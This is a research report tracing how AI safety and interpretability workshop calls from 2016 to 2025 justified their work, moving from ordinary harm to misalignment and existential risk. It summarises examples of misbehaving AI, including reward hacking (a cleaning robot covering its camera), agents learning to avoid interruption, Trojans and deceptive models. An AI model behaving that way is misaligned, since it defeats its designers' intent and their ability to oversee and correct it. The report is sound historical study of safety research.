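Two of the six organisers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In the three weeks before ICML 2016, MIRI held its *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* in Berkeley and devoted the first week to transparency. MIRI explained on the event's page that people often find it prohibitively difficult to understand an AI system's internal states and reasoning, which makes it harder to anticipate the system's behaviour and correct its errors. This safety argument for interpretability doesn't appear in the workshop call, which doesn't mention transparency or interpretability.

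Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) went further in *CfP: NIPS workshop on Reliable Machine Learning*, the call for the NIPS edition in Barcelona that December. They asked how to build and deploy autonomous systems safely "on a scale where human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible". They also added the subject of value learning, which covered how a system could learn to balance everything people care about, how it should act when it is unsure what they value, and how to make sure it reflects its users' values.

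Together, these passages describe autonomous systems that people can't watch closely and whose goals may differ from people's. The passages only just qualify as describing misalignment, because the organisers again gave cars and surgical assistants as their examples.

The abstract for *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* on the NeurIPS website keeps the question about monitoring but omits value learning. Its only reference to a system's goals is a passing mention of adapting to "new situations or objectives", so it counts as a text about general safety rather than misalignment. Anyone relying on the website would therefore date the first text about misalignment to December 2017, more than a year after the organisers had sent one to a mailing list.

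The words "existential risk" appear in the September 2016 call only in the name of a sponsor, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, which helped to pay for the workshop. CSER reported that the meeting featured 29 papers on AI safety and encouraged leading researchers to publish on the subject. It didn't mention extinction there either. The sponsorship is good evidence that people worried about existential risk valued the workshop, but not that the organisers gave existential risk as a reason for it.

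The three texts from 2016 contain hints of long-term dangers, but none mentions interpretability by name. The closest term is monitoring, which the conference abstract explains as "allowing humans to meaningfully track the state of the system". The researchers in Barcelona who did write about interpretability named no dangers.

### The Aligned AI workshop, 2017

The next edition of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, at ICML in Sydney in August 2017, was less explicit than the first two. The abstract on the conference site, ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, opens with the question of when we can trust a system that has performed well in the past to keep doing so. It still mentions self-driving cars and surgical assistants, but it drops value learning and the phrases about the long run, systems too large for people to monitor, and the safety of AI applications, leaving only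 ordinary harm.

The organisers may have found a better place for the long-term questions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jacob Steinhardt, who organised the Sydney meeting with two others, also organised a workshop entirely about alignment at NIPS that December. It took place in Long Beach two days after the symposium on interpretable machine learning.

The abstract of *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, by Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues, plainly describes misalignment. They noted that employers already have trouble with employees whose incentives differ from theirs, and wrote that "we should expect similar challenges" with artificial agents. They pointed out that programs trained by reward often "hack" the reward, finding ways to score highly without doing what the designers wanted. They also thought it crucial to have trustworthy answers "as AI capabilities develop".

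Interpretability appears in one phrase in brackets, "transparency to human inspection". It is the last of three methods for making AI systems reliable. The others are adversarial training, in which developers train a system on inputs designed to fool it, and "KWIK-style learning", in which a system indicates when it can't determine an answer. The organisers wanted these methods to handle unusual data, deliberately misleading data and faulty assumptions in a model.

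The organisers gave a modest reason for transparency, which was that people who can inspect a system may be able to keep it reliable when conditions change. They didn't suggest that inspection could reveal misaligned incentives, even though their abstract is about such incentives and the connection seems obvious now. None of the talk titles in the programme mentions transparency or interpretability. Most of the talks were about learning what people want, making systems robust, or keeping them safe while people interrupt or correct them.

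In 2017 the workshop covered misalignment, but probably not as a reason to study interpretability. The organisers placed the phrase containing "inspection" under reliability, and put oversight under a separate heading on learning complex rewards. One could still argue that "inspection" implies a concern with misalignment, since an inspector who can see how a system works might also notice that it has the wrong goal.

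### Safe Machine Learning, 2019

The Safe Machine Learning workshop, held in New Orleans in May 2019, brought the two subjects together. In the abstract on ICLR's website, the organisers called current algorithms "brittle and opaque" and said they often pursue objectives "misaligned with human preferences". They expected many of these problems to get worse as systems advance, for example because a more capable system can find cleverer ways to exploit a badly specified objective.

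The organisers divided the field into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance ("monitoring, understanding and controlling system activity"). Interpretability comes first under assurance. They wanted it to show whether a system works as intended, by which they meant "well specified and robust".

The organisers asked interpretability researchers to check whether a system is "well specified", which includes looking for faults in its reward. Suppose designers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera shows no dirt. A robot that covers the camera gets the full reward. If the designers test it with the same reward, it passes, because the fault is in the reward itself. Someone who could tell what the robot's network had learned to aim for might notice that it was a dark picture rather than a clean floor.

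The 2019 text is therefore the earliest of these in which organisers gave misaligned systems as a reason for studying interpretability. They didn't spell out the argument, so readers have to infer it from the interpretability entry and the introduction together. Still, the connection is much closer than a phrase in brackets. The concern with control is more obvious under "Interruptibility", a topic in the same category, where the organisers warned that an agent may learn to avoid interruptions by its supervisor if being interrupted reduces its reward.

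The abstract also uses the word "catastrophically" twice, but not in the sense of catastrophe used here. In its first use, under "Worst-case robustness", it means "extremely poorly". The organisers asked how to train systems that never perform extremely poorly, and whether one can ensure that a trained system "never fails catastrophically, or bound this probability". To bound the probability is to prove that it lies below some figure, as an engineer might want to do for the brakes of a self-driving car.

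The second use concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The organisers wanted algorithms that never fail catastrophically "even at training time". A program can't learn to fly a helicopter by crashing it, for example. Catastrophe has the same narrow sense here as in Lipton's 2016 paper.

The organisers wrote about a trained system or an algorithm failing, without mentioning the scale of the harm, and neither use is connected to the entry on interpretability. The text therefore belongs under misalignment, although the organisers would probably have agreed that a very powerful system might do enormous damage in a single failure.

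### The ML Safety workshop and its prizes, 2022

The ML Safety workshop took place online on 9 December 2022 as part of NeurIPS. Its organisers took their four subjects from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). *Unsolved Problems* named them robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety, which is the safety of the conditions in which people use a system. The organisers kept the first three names and changed the last to "systemic safety". Steinhardt, one of the people behind the 2016 and 2017 workshops, also helped to shape this one's agenda as a co-author of the paper.

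In the paper's abstract, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that safety should be a leading research priority because machine learning systems are growing, gaining new abilities and entering "high-stakes settings". This is a general safety argument, similar to the one the mechanistic interpretability workshop organisers made in 2024.

The workshop's organisers were more explicit when they announced it in an online forum post. They described it as, to their knowledge, the first at a top machine learning conference to "emphasize and explicitly discuss x-risks". They would award $100,000, half for the best papers and half for papers that adequately explained how their work relates to existential risk. To qualify for the second half, a paper's analysis had to engage with existing arguments for existential risks or with strategies to reduce them.

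The post also gives the most explicit reason for interpretability in any of these safety workshops. The organisers placed interpretability under monitoring and wrote that it "could be useful for understanding the goals/thought processes of advanced AI systems". The same category included research on Trojans, hidden functions that make a network suddenly change its behaviour under certain conditions. A network with a Trojan can pass ordinary tests that don't create those conditions, so the reason for looking inside it is much the same as in the later argument about deceptive models.

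Even here, the organisers left readers to infer that people might go extinct if nobody could read an advanced system's goals. They wrote only that the workshop was about existential risk, that monitoring was part of it, and that interpretability might reveal such a system's goals. The workshop as a whole clearly belongs at the existential-risk level, but the sentence about interpretability, read on its own, is about misalignment and is hedged with "could".

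The organisers' notice in the ML Safety Newsletter is closer to an official call. It lists the four subjects, gives the deadline of 30 September, and links to the workshop's website. The newsletter is meant for machine learning researchers in general, and the notice's wording differs from the forum post's in several ways.

The heading over the prizes is "Awards for Best Papers and AI Risk Analyses", without the "x". The second $50,000 is for papers that discuss how they relate to reducing "catastrophic or existential risks from AI". This is somewhat broader than existential risk alone, since a paper on AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, might address a catastrophe without addressing extinction. The notice also omits the claim that the workshop is the first of its kind.

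The biggest difference for this report is that the newsletter, unlike the forum post, doesn't mention interpretability. It describes monitoring as "detecting malicious use and discovering unexpected model functionality" and leaves out goals and thought processes. A researcher who read only the newsletter would learn that the organisers cared about existential risk, but not that they thought interpretability could help with it. The full call on the workshop's website may have been milder or stronger than either announcement. But the organisers used the word "existential" in the newsletter too, so they didn't reserve it for the forum's readers.

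The newsletter is also the only one of these texts that uses "catastrophic" for harm on a very large scale, and it does so in the same phrase as "existential". Organisers went straight from misalignment to existential risk, which suggests that the levels are useful for sorting texts but that organisers didn't move through them one at a time.

The prizes show what the organisers wanted people to write about. They are weaker evidence of why anyone did the research, because a researcher with an ordinary paper on heat maps could add a discussion of existential risk to try to win one. Authors could also leave out existential risk entirely and still compete for a best-paper award.

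### Was the 2022 workshop the first?

The organisers hedged their claim with "to our knowledge" and limited it to top machine learning conferences and to workshops that both emphasised and explicitly discussed existential risk.

The best counterexample comes from SafeAI, a workshop at the 2022 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It took place at the end of February, more than nine months before the NeurIPS meeting, and its programme included "Near-Term AI as an Existential Risk Factor", by Ben Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen. The title suggests that AI of the kind people already had could contribute to existential risk, which doesn't fit the usual division between near-term and long-term safety. The programme listed a paper in the same session on an interpretable method for imitating a complex system's decisions.

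A workshop at AAAI, a major conference, did discuss existential risk earlier in 2022, but it didn't emphasise the topic. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had two minutes to introduce their poster, shortly before the first day ended, and their paper's title reflects their wishes more than the organisers'. One can reasonably say that AAAI isn't a machine learning conference because it covers the whole of AI, but this is a technicality, since many machine learning researchers publish there.

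Another safety workshop took place in Vienna that July, at a joint meeting of IJCAI and the European conference on AI. Its call, *AISafety 2022* (2022), asked how explainability, transparency, ethics and accountability "relate to, or contribute to" the safety of a system, and how a system's capability and generality affect its level of risk. These questions could lead to discussion of existential risk, but the call counts as general safety because its stated goal was "trustable intelligent autonomy" and it combines older concerns about trust, ethics and law with safety engineering.

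The earlier NIPS and ICLR workshops are better candidates in one respect, because they took place at top machine learning conferences, but their organisers never named existential risk as a concern. Participants may well have discussed extinction anyway. The programme for the Aligned AI workshop ended with an informal discussion of open problems in alignment, and it would be surprising if the subject never came up, though a published call or abstract can't show whether it did.

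The claim is therefore reasonably accurate about emphasis in writing, but it would be false if it covered any mention of existential risk at any large AI conference.

### Workshops devoted to interpretability, to the end of 2025

The table lists the texts by meeting date and distinguishes between interpretability workshops, safety workshops and the one debugging workshop. "None" means the organisers did not cite any harm as a reason for the research.

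| Meeting | Workshop and text | Subject | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML, call | Safety | General safety | AI that is "beneficial in the long run" |
| December 2016 | Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems, NIPS, abstract | Interpretability | None | Insight into data |
| December 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, NIPS, abstract | Safety | General safety | Autonomous systems that people can't easily monitor |
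| December 2016 | The same workshop, full call | Safety | Misalignment | Adds systems that may not reflect users' values |
| August 2017 | WHI, ICML, abstract | Interpretability | Ordinary harm | Bad decisions by doctors, judges and executives |
| August 2017 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML, abstract | Safety | Ordinary harm | Self-driving cars and surgical assistants |
| December 2017 | Interpretable Machine Learning, NIPS symposium, abstract | Interpretability | General safety | "Safe AI" |
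| December 2017 | Aligned AI, NIPS, abstract | Safety | Misalignment | Artificial agents with misaligned incentives |
| 2018 to 2025 | BlackboxNLP, calls | Interpretability | None | Understanding what networks compute |
| May 2019 | Debugging Machine Learning Models, ICLR, abstract | Debugging | Ordinary harm | Mistakes about jobs, bail, parole and loans |
| May 2019 | Safe Machine Learning, ICLR, abstract | Safety | Misalignment | Misaligned objectives, worse in advanced systems |
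| July 2022 | AISafety, IJCAI, call | Safety | General safety | Contribution of explainability to safety |
| December 2022 | ML Safety, NeurIPS, forum post and newsletter | Safety | Existential risk | Prizes for analyses of existential risk |
| July 2024 | Mechanistic Interpretability, ICML, call | Interpretability | General safety | "High-stakes situations" |
| December 2025 | Mechanistic Interpretability, NeurIPS, home page | Interpretability | Misalignment | Detecting deceptive behaviour |

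Calls for papers from safety workshops first raised misalignment in 2016 and existential risk in 2022. Those from interpretability workshops first raised misalignment in 2025, six years after the Safe Machine Learning organisers had given it as a reason to study interpretability, and did not raise existential risk. The 2022 workshop that raised existential risk welcomed interpretability papers, but it was a safety workshop.

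The level of explicitness fell as well as rose. In 2024 the mechanistic interpretability organisers were less explicit than the ML Safety organisers had been in 2022, and no more explicit on this scale than the organisers of the 2017 symposium. BlackboxNLP's organisers gave scientific reasons throughout, so the whole field never changed its language in any one year.

The 2025 home page is the hardest of the interpretability texts to classify. Some readers would have taken "deceptive behavior" as a reference to catastrophe, because Dario Amodei had published his essay on deceptive and power-seeking AI earlier that year, while others would have thought of a chatbot that claims to have run a program when it hasn't. The text therefore stays in the misalignment category under the rule for ambiguous phrases.

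The evidence that no interpretability workshop went further is fairly strong for the 2024 and 2025 mechanistic workshops. Their organisers had plenty of room on their own websites to mention catastrophe, and these are the workshops where one would most expect to find it. The evidence is weaker for WHI because most of the surviving texts are short, though the full 2020 call shows no sign of interest in catastrophe.

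Other omissions are harder to rule out, and a single sentence in a missing call could change the answer. The proposal that ICML reportedly rejected for 2025 may have contained stronger language. Smaller meetings outside the main conferences are less well documented, and some of their organisers did care about safety, as the panel at the 2024 meeting in Boston shows.

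## Whether the wording reflects the audience or the organisers' aims

Neel Nanda has helped organise all three mechanistic interpretability workshops. On the *About Me* page of his website, he writes that he sees the main goal of his work as "reducing existential risk from AI". This reason does not appear in any of the workshops' surviving calls. There are at least four plausible explanations for its absence, and different ones may apply to different organisers.

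Organisers may be writing for the academics who select workshops. NeurIPS rejected nearly three-quarters of its workshop proposals in 2024, so proposers have good reason to leave out anything that might annoy a reviewer. A reviewer who thinks talk of extinction is silly may mark the proposal down for mentioning it. Leaving it out is less of a risk, because reviewers who take extinction seriously will probably see the value of interpretability anyway. If the organisers then base their call for papers on the proposal, the call will keep the mild wording.

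The organisers may choose their wording to suit the people they want to attend. A workshop needs papers, reviewers and speakers, and a linguist who studies how networks represent grammar may decide not to take part in a meeting about human extinction. The organisers also have to agree with each other, so a call signed by seven people will tend to contain reasons that all seven accept.

Some organisers may mean what they write. Many researchers find neural networks fascinating and would study them even if AI posed no danger. Others may think present harms, such as unfair bail decisions, deserve more attention than catastrophes that might never happen. They can point to people whom software has already harmed, and they may worry that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from those people.

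These explanations predict different things about what the same people write elsewhere:

| Explanation | Proposal to the conference | Public call | Personal writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection committees | Mild | Mild | Explicit about catastrophe |
| Contributors with different aims | Could be explicit | Mild | Explicit, for some organisers |
| Science comes first | Curiosity | Curiosity | Curiosity |
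| Present risks come first | Present harms | Present harms | Present harms |

### The 2024 workshop

The organisers announced the 2024 workshop on the Alignment Forum after ICML had accepted it, so they could safely have written that interpretability might prevent a catastrophe. Instead, they stressed the field's growing legitimacy in academia.

This counts somewhat against the idea that organisers hide their fears from academics and share them with safety researchers. But the forum's readers already knew the argument about catastrophe, while academic acceptance was new to them, and people rarely repeat a reason that everyone present accepts.

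What organisers have told wider audiences is better evidence. In February 2023 Nanda gave an interview that the Future of Life Institute published as *Neel Nanda on Avoiding an AI Catastrophe with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The same year, in The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he said it would be "so embarrassing if we make AGI and it kills everyone" when researchers could have interpreted it but hadn't tried hard enough. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.)

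The 2024 call doesn't mention extinction, although Nanda was worried about it. His interest in the science was also sincere. In the Inside View interview he described his reaction to the field as "This is so fun!" and called the structure inside models "so pretty". He also said he had decided to work on alignment long before he became excited about it. The early arguments about AI safety had made sense to him, but for years he thought of alignment as an abstract problem that might matter in a century. When he and his co-organisers listed "basic science" among the topics for 2024, he probably wanted those papers partly for their own sake.

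There is less evidence about the other six organisers. Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, and gave the welcome remarks at the 2024 NEMI meeting, which had a panel on keeping AI safe. Fazl Barez led the November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and Mor Geva was one of its senior advisers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls AI safety "one of the defining challenges of our time" and argues that standard safety training doesn't hold up against deceptive models. Elsewhere it recommends the research for reasons "beyond safety applications", and describes curiosity about complicated systems as one of the oldest motives in science. At least two of the 2024 organisers were therefore willing to put safety first in an academic text, though they wrote it more than two years after the call and may have changed their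 minds in between.

The organisers' wish to attract contributors with different aims seems to explain the 2024 wording best. In the ICML call, they complained that much of the work took place in "relatively disparate circles", and they wanted to bring industry and academia together. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how far apart some of these circles were. One group of researchers came from natural language processing and had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP. Another came to language models from outside that field, often because they thought the models posed an existential risk that better understanding could reduce. Until mid-2023 these newcomers mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some people in the alignment community argued against publishing at all, in case it helped others build dangerous AI.

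The two groups used similar methods, but relations were poor when they met. Established researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing old techniques and ignoring five years of work. The organisers evidently wanted the critics at the 2024 workshop, since Saphra was on the panel. Opening the call with the risk of extinction would have given only one group's reason for coming. No organiser has given this as the reason for the wording, so it is an inference, but it fits their other choices.

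Fear of selection committees explains less of the wording. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's 2026 abstract, which seems to come from their proposal, mentions safety but not the "deceptive behavior" described on their public home page, so they may have been slightly more careful with the committee. But NeurIPS had accepted a workshop about misaligned agents in 2017, and one with prizes for work on existential risk in 2022.

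Organisers might also fear a catastrophe but doubt that interpretability would prevent it. Barez and his colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that many researchers assume a model is safer once people understand it, and that this assumption is "largely untested". An honest organiser with such doubts would avoid promising that interpretability will prevent a catastrophe. However, Nanda's interview with 80,000 Hours and his essay on deceptive AI show that he became more doubtful between the 2024 and 2025 workshops, while the organisers' wording became more explicit. Doubt is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the mild wording of 2024.

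### Caution in 2016

Academic opinion probably had more influence on safety workshops in 2016. In *Transcript*, a podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) recalled watching all four of that summer's White House symposia on AI and noticing how often researchers stood up and insisted that talks cover only short-term issues.

People who did worry about the long term wrote with such colleagues in mind. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) presented the subject as one of "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of real systems. Chris Olah introduced the paper on Google's research blog in a post titled *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He wrote that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that it was essential to ground the concerns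 in real machine learning research.

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's co-authors, organised both Reliable Machine Learning workshops that year. He had already explained his views as a doctoral student, in an essay that Younix later translated into Chinese as *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He discussed AI that could outperform people in all or nearly all domains, and headed one part of the essay "Long-term Goals, Near-term Research". The heading also fits his call for the NIPS workshop, which raised long-term questions and used cars and surgical assistants as examples. CSER, one of the sponsors, noted that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field".

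Olah and Steinhardt seem to have believed that the best way to prepare for advanced AI was to study existing systems. If so, the examples in the call were sincere as well as tactful. Steinhardt also recognised that a philosophical approach to AI risk, which starts from the limit of very advanced AI, "often sounds more 'sci-fi like'". In *More Is Different for AI*, a 2022 post for the Alignment Forum, he contrasted it with an engineering approach, which starts from current systems.

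None of this shows that the organisers of early interpretability workshops were holding anything back. Adrian Weller helped to organise both kinds of workshop. In December 2016 he and his co-organisers asked for work on value learning, and eight months later he co-organised WHI, whose abstract covers only ordinary harm. He also helped to organise Safe Machine Learning (ICLR, 2019), and a month later he, Been Kim and Kush Varshney helped to organise a workshop on human-in-the-loop learning (ICML, 2019).

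All these proposals went to machine learning academics for selection, so the audience doesn't easily account for how much the texts differ. The differences are better explained by who Weller's co-organisers were and what each meeting was about. The simplest reading of the WHI abstract is that its organisers meant what they wrote, and were worried about bad decisions by doctors and judges or wanted to help them use better models.

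### The vision workshop's two texts

In June 2025, researchers from MIT, Berkeley, Oxford and elsewhere held a workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision at CVPR, the main conference on computer vision. They also applied for funding through Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects, many of them in AI safety. If organisers adjust the reasons they give to suit their readers, the application should contain more about catastrophe than the workshop's call for papers does.

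The organisers wrote that understanding models matters more as AI enters healthcare, driving and security, and that it could help eliminate "bias, harmful content, and hallucinations". Under ethics, they gave bias and hallucination as their examples of unsafe behaviour, and the call contains nothing about catastrophe.

The organisers probably pasted their conference proposal into the application to donors. The application explains why the workshop would interest people beyond "the CVPR audience", compares it with other CVPR workshops, and answers a question about merging it with other submissions, which a donor would have little reason to ask. Workshop proposals had been due on 20 October 2024, according to CVPR's call. If the organisers did reuse their proposal, donors and the selection committee read much the same text.

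For the public call for papers, the organisers kept all ten topics almost word for word but cut the paragraphs explaining their motivation. The closest they come to giving a reason is in the topic on editing models, where they ask how to make a model "more safe, less biased, and suited for specific tasks". The conference's page, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, by Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues, gives no reason. The fuller text shows ordinary concern about present systems and curiosity about how networks see, rather than the hidden fears that someone with only the call might suspect.

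It was the donor, Nanda, who argued from AI safety. He had suggested that the organisers apply, and in a comment below the application he called mechanistic interpretability "an impactful field of safety" and said he cared about having "a thriving academic field". He expected the workshop to go ahead without his donation and wanted to pay for extras such as dinners where speakers and organisers could meet.

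This weakens the comparison, because organisers don't need to persuade a donor who has already encouraged them. They may also have been too busy to write a second text. Still, they knew that others studied networks for safety reasons. In the Manifund application they suggested that more people interpret language models than vision models because language research has traditionally been "closely related to safety".

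### New people or changed minds

Three people connect the workshops of the 2010s with the mechanistic ones, but none of these links is good evidence of a change of mind. Been Kim organised WHI and the 2016 NIPS workshop, then was a keynote speaker at NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025). By then she was at Google DeepMind, where Nanda also works. Accepting an invitation to speak doesn't mean she shared the organisers' reasons or helped write them.

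Julius Adebayo is a better candidate, since he helped to organise both the 2019 debugging workshop and the 2025 mechanistic one. In 2019 he and his co-organisers wrote about bail and loans. The home page of the 2025 workshop, which he organised with twelve others, mentions deception. This difference doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind. His experiments on hospital tags tested whether people can find a fault they have no reason to suspect, and finding a model's concealed goal is a harder version of the same problem.

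Steinhardt's concern about advanced AI goes back to at least 2015. In 2017 he helped organise a workshop on misaligned agents, and in 2019 he, Adebayo and colleagues described the debugging workshop entirely in terms of ordinary mistakes. His wording therefore changed with the workshop, becoming milder even though his concern apparently continued.

The interpretability workshops of 2024 and 2025 differ from the early ones mostly because new people organised them. Of the thirteen organisers in 2025, only Adebayo had helped to run one of the main workshops of 2016 to 2020. The newcomers also brought their own motives. Nanda was worried about catastrophe before he organised any of these workshops, so he didn't come to the subject through years of work on heat maps.

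The change from "undesirable behavior" in 2024 to "deceptive behavior" in 2025 is harder to explain. Five of the seven 2024 organisers returned (Barez, Chan, Geiger, Nanda and Yin), and eight others joined them, including people from the safety organisations FAR.AI and MATS. Nanda, at least, already knew of the danger of deceptive models. One of the new organisers may have written the phrase, or the returning ones may have felt freer to use it once the workshop was established and there was more evidence of such models.

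### Language models, the 2023 statement and money

Circumstances outside the workshops also changed between 2020 and 2025, and the rise of large language models is the change most likely to have mattered. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" for research on vision networks, to distinguish it from heat maps, and how his group turned to language in 2021. As language models improved, they attracted people who feared what such systems might become. The models also influenced the calls directly. In 2024 the organisers listed jailbreaks and hallucinations, which are mainly problems of language models.

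But language models can't fully explain the change in wording. BlackboxNLP's organisers worked on the same models throughout these years and never cited a harm as a reason for their research. The new models seem to have changed the wording mostly where they attracted new people.

The Statement on AI Risk is a much less likely cause of the change in wording. The Center for AI Safety published this one-sentence statement in May 2023, calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, and hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed it. It may well have made the subject more respectable, but the only evidence that it influenced the wording is its timing, which doesn't fit very well. NeurIPS had hosted the workshop with existential-risk prizes the year before, and Nanda's interview about avoiding a catastrophe came out three months before the statement. Neither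 the 2024 call nor the 2025 home page mentions it. If the statement had made organisers bolder, the change should have appeared in the 2024 call, a year later, but the wording there was still mild.

The role of safety funders is better documented. The Open Philanthropy Project helped to pay for the 2016 NIPS workshop. In 2021 it requested proposals for reducing risks from advanced AI, including work to advance the "mechanistic understanding of neural networks", and Olah wrote the part on interpretability, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Mechanistic interpretability*. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, have given millions to the field. They also describe the training programme MATS as a key route into the field for people from outside machine learning. Nanda mentors researchers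 there, and its London director helped to organise the 2025 workshop.

Organisers need outside money. NeurIPS (2025) told proposers for its workshops in Mexico City that it doesn't pay organisers' or speakers' travel costs, and that some past workshops had found sponsors. Funders could therefore influence what organisers write, but there is little sign that they did. The 2016 organisers took CSER's money without giving existential risk as a reason for their workshop. The vision organisers asked for safety funding with a text about bias and hallucination, and Nanda supported them anyway. Funders mainly influenced who could afford to enter the field and meet others in it. The 2022 existential-risk prizes are the clearest case of money tied to explicit language.

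## Whether the accepted papers matched the stated aims

Calls for papers may steer a field, because researchers who want a place on the programme start working on what the organisers ask for. But a call, like a prize, can also change how researchers describe a project without changing which project they choose. If researchers are only adding the stated motivation to work they would have done anyway, calls are good evidence about organisers but poor evidence about interpretability research.

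For any single workshop, the timetable favours the second view. The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2024 opened submissions on 12 May and closed them on 29 May, and they welcomed papers already under review elsewhere. Few people could have started and finished a project in response to the call. WHI also included existing work. Kim, Varshney and Weller (2018), in *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, list a paper on networks that read electrocardiograms, which had been online since May 2017. The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* include a paper on finding topics in text whose record credits it to a different ICML workshop, on machine learning for social good. Either its authors submitted it to both workshops, despite their different purposes, or someone entered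 the wrong workshop in the record.

Calls might still influence research with a delay, if people read one year's call and submit the next year. The 2024 organisers asked for a "fair fight" between mechanistic interpretability and simpler methods, and in 2025 Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a comparison, between sparse autoencoders and linear probes. But Neel Nanda, one of the organisers, also co-wrote the comparison, so the call and the paper may both have come from doubts he already had. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, the organisers' forum announcement, describes the workshop as a "lagging indicator" of the field's legitimacy, which suggests they saw it as following the field rather than leading it. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno likewise built their 2026 programme around a debate that researchers had already started.

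### The 2019 workshop in numbers

The organisers of Safe Machine Learning, the ICLR 2019 workshop, wanted to bring near-term and long-term safety researchers together. Krakovna counted the accepted papers afterwards:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Long-term safety | 5 |
| Adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) | 14 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
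| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |
| Total | 35 |

Long-term safety made up 14% of the programme. The organisers had divided safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Of the 30 near-term papers, 22 belong under robustness, if safe reinforcement learning counts there, and only two, both on fairness, belong under specification.

Krakovna says the accepted papers were skewed because half of the near-term submissions were about adversarial examples. This fits the acceptances, since 14 of the 30 near-term papers (47%) were on that topic. The reviewers seem to have accepted topics in roughly the proportions they received them. They had little room to do otherwise, because with five long-term papers, an even split between near-term and long-term work would have meant rejecting 25 of the 30 near-term papers.

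The organisers had more control over the talks and kept to their plan, with one invited and one contributed talk in each of the three areas. Cynthia Rudin argued in her talk that interpretability helps with research problems in every area of safety, and a panel on overlaps reached much the same main conclusion.

Krakovna classed all five interpretability papers as near-term, so her count gives no sign that anyone took up the organisers' suggestion of using interpretability to check whether a system is well specified. The five papers she classed as long-term were about other subjects. One studied programs that make their task easier instead of doing it well, such as a household robot that must predict whether its owner will want coffee and wakes the owner early to make the prediction easier. Another proposed private regulators for AI companies, overseen by governments.

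This evidence isn't enough to call the workshop a failure. About 100 people came, and a count of papers can't show whether researchers from the two groups talked to each other. Panellists also argued that work on adversarial examples can help with alignment, because a system that games its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for that reward. If they were right, some of the 14 papers also served the long-term aim. But someone on the panel also warned that solutions to near-term problems might not transfer.

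### Aims in the titles at WHI

The WHI proceedings list only titles, so each paper is classified by its title. A paper counts as pursuing an aim if its title mentions what the interpretability is for, meaning a consequential decision, someone's trust or rights, a fault to find, or something to learn. A paper whose title mentions only a method or a type of model counts as having no aim. Each paper counts once. The results are compared with the 2017 abstract, in which the organisers argued that doctors, judges and executives need models they can trust.

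| Aim mentioned in the title | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential decisions, or trust | 3 | 4 |
| Law, or people's control over inferences about them | 2 | 0 |
| Finding discrimination or bugs | 0 | 0 |
| Learning about the world or about networks | 3 | 1 |
| None | 16 | 12 |
| Total | 24 | 17 |

The three decision papers in 2016 were about sorting people by risk, a clock-drawing test, and the diagnosis of breast scans. The four in 2018 were about education, fraud, electrocardiograms, and whether telling people a model's accuracy affects their trust in it. No title in either year mentions judges or executives. About 70% of the papers have no aim in the title. Typical examples are "Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable" and "Deep Neural Decision Trees".

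Some of these choices are debatable. Two of the 2016 papers were about recommending products, films or something similar, and someone who considers that a consequential decision would count five papers in the first row instead of three. A title is also a poor guide to a paper's purpose. This rule counts Lipton's paper on the "mythos" of interpretability and Varshney and colleagues' proof that interpretability helps people decide as having no aim, although they are two of the most direct discussions of purpose that WHI published. Many of the other papers probably mention doctors or trust in their first paragraph. The count therefore understates how many papers stated a motivation. It is better evidence that authors expected a method, rather than a use, to attract readers.

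The absence of fairness and debugging from the titles is more interesting, because an author who had found discrimination in a model would have good reason to mention it there. Papers about discrimination may have gone to FAT/ML instead.

### The 2024 prize winners

The ICML 2024 organisers accepted 93 papers and gave prizes or honourable mentions to five. None of the five titles mentions high-stakes situations or undesirable behaviour, which the organisers gave as reasons for the research.

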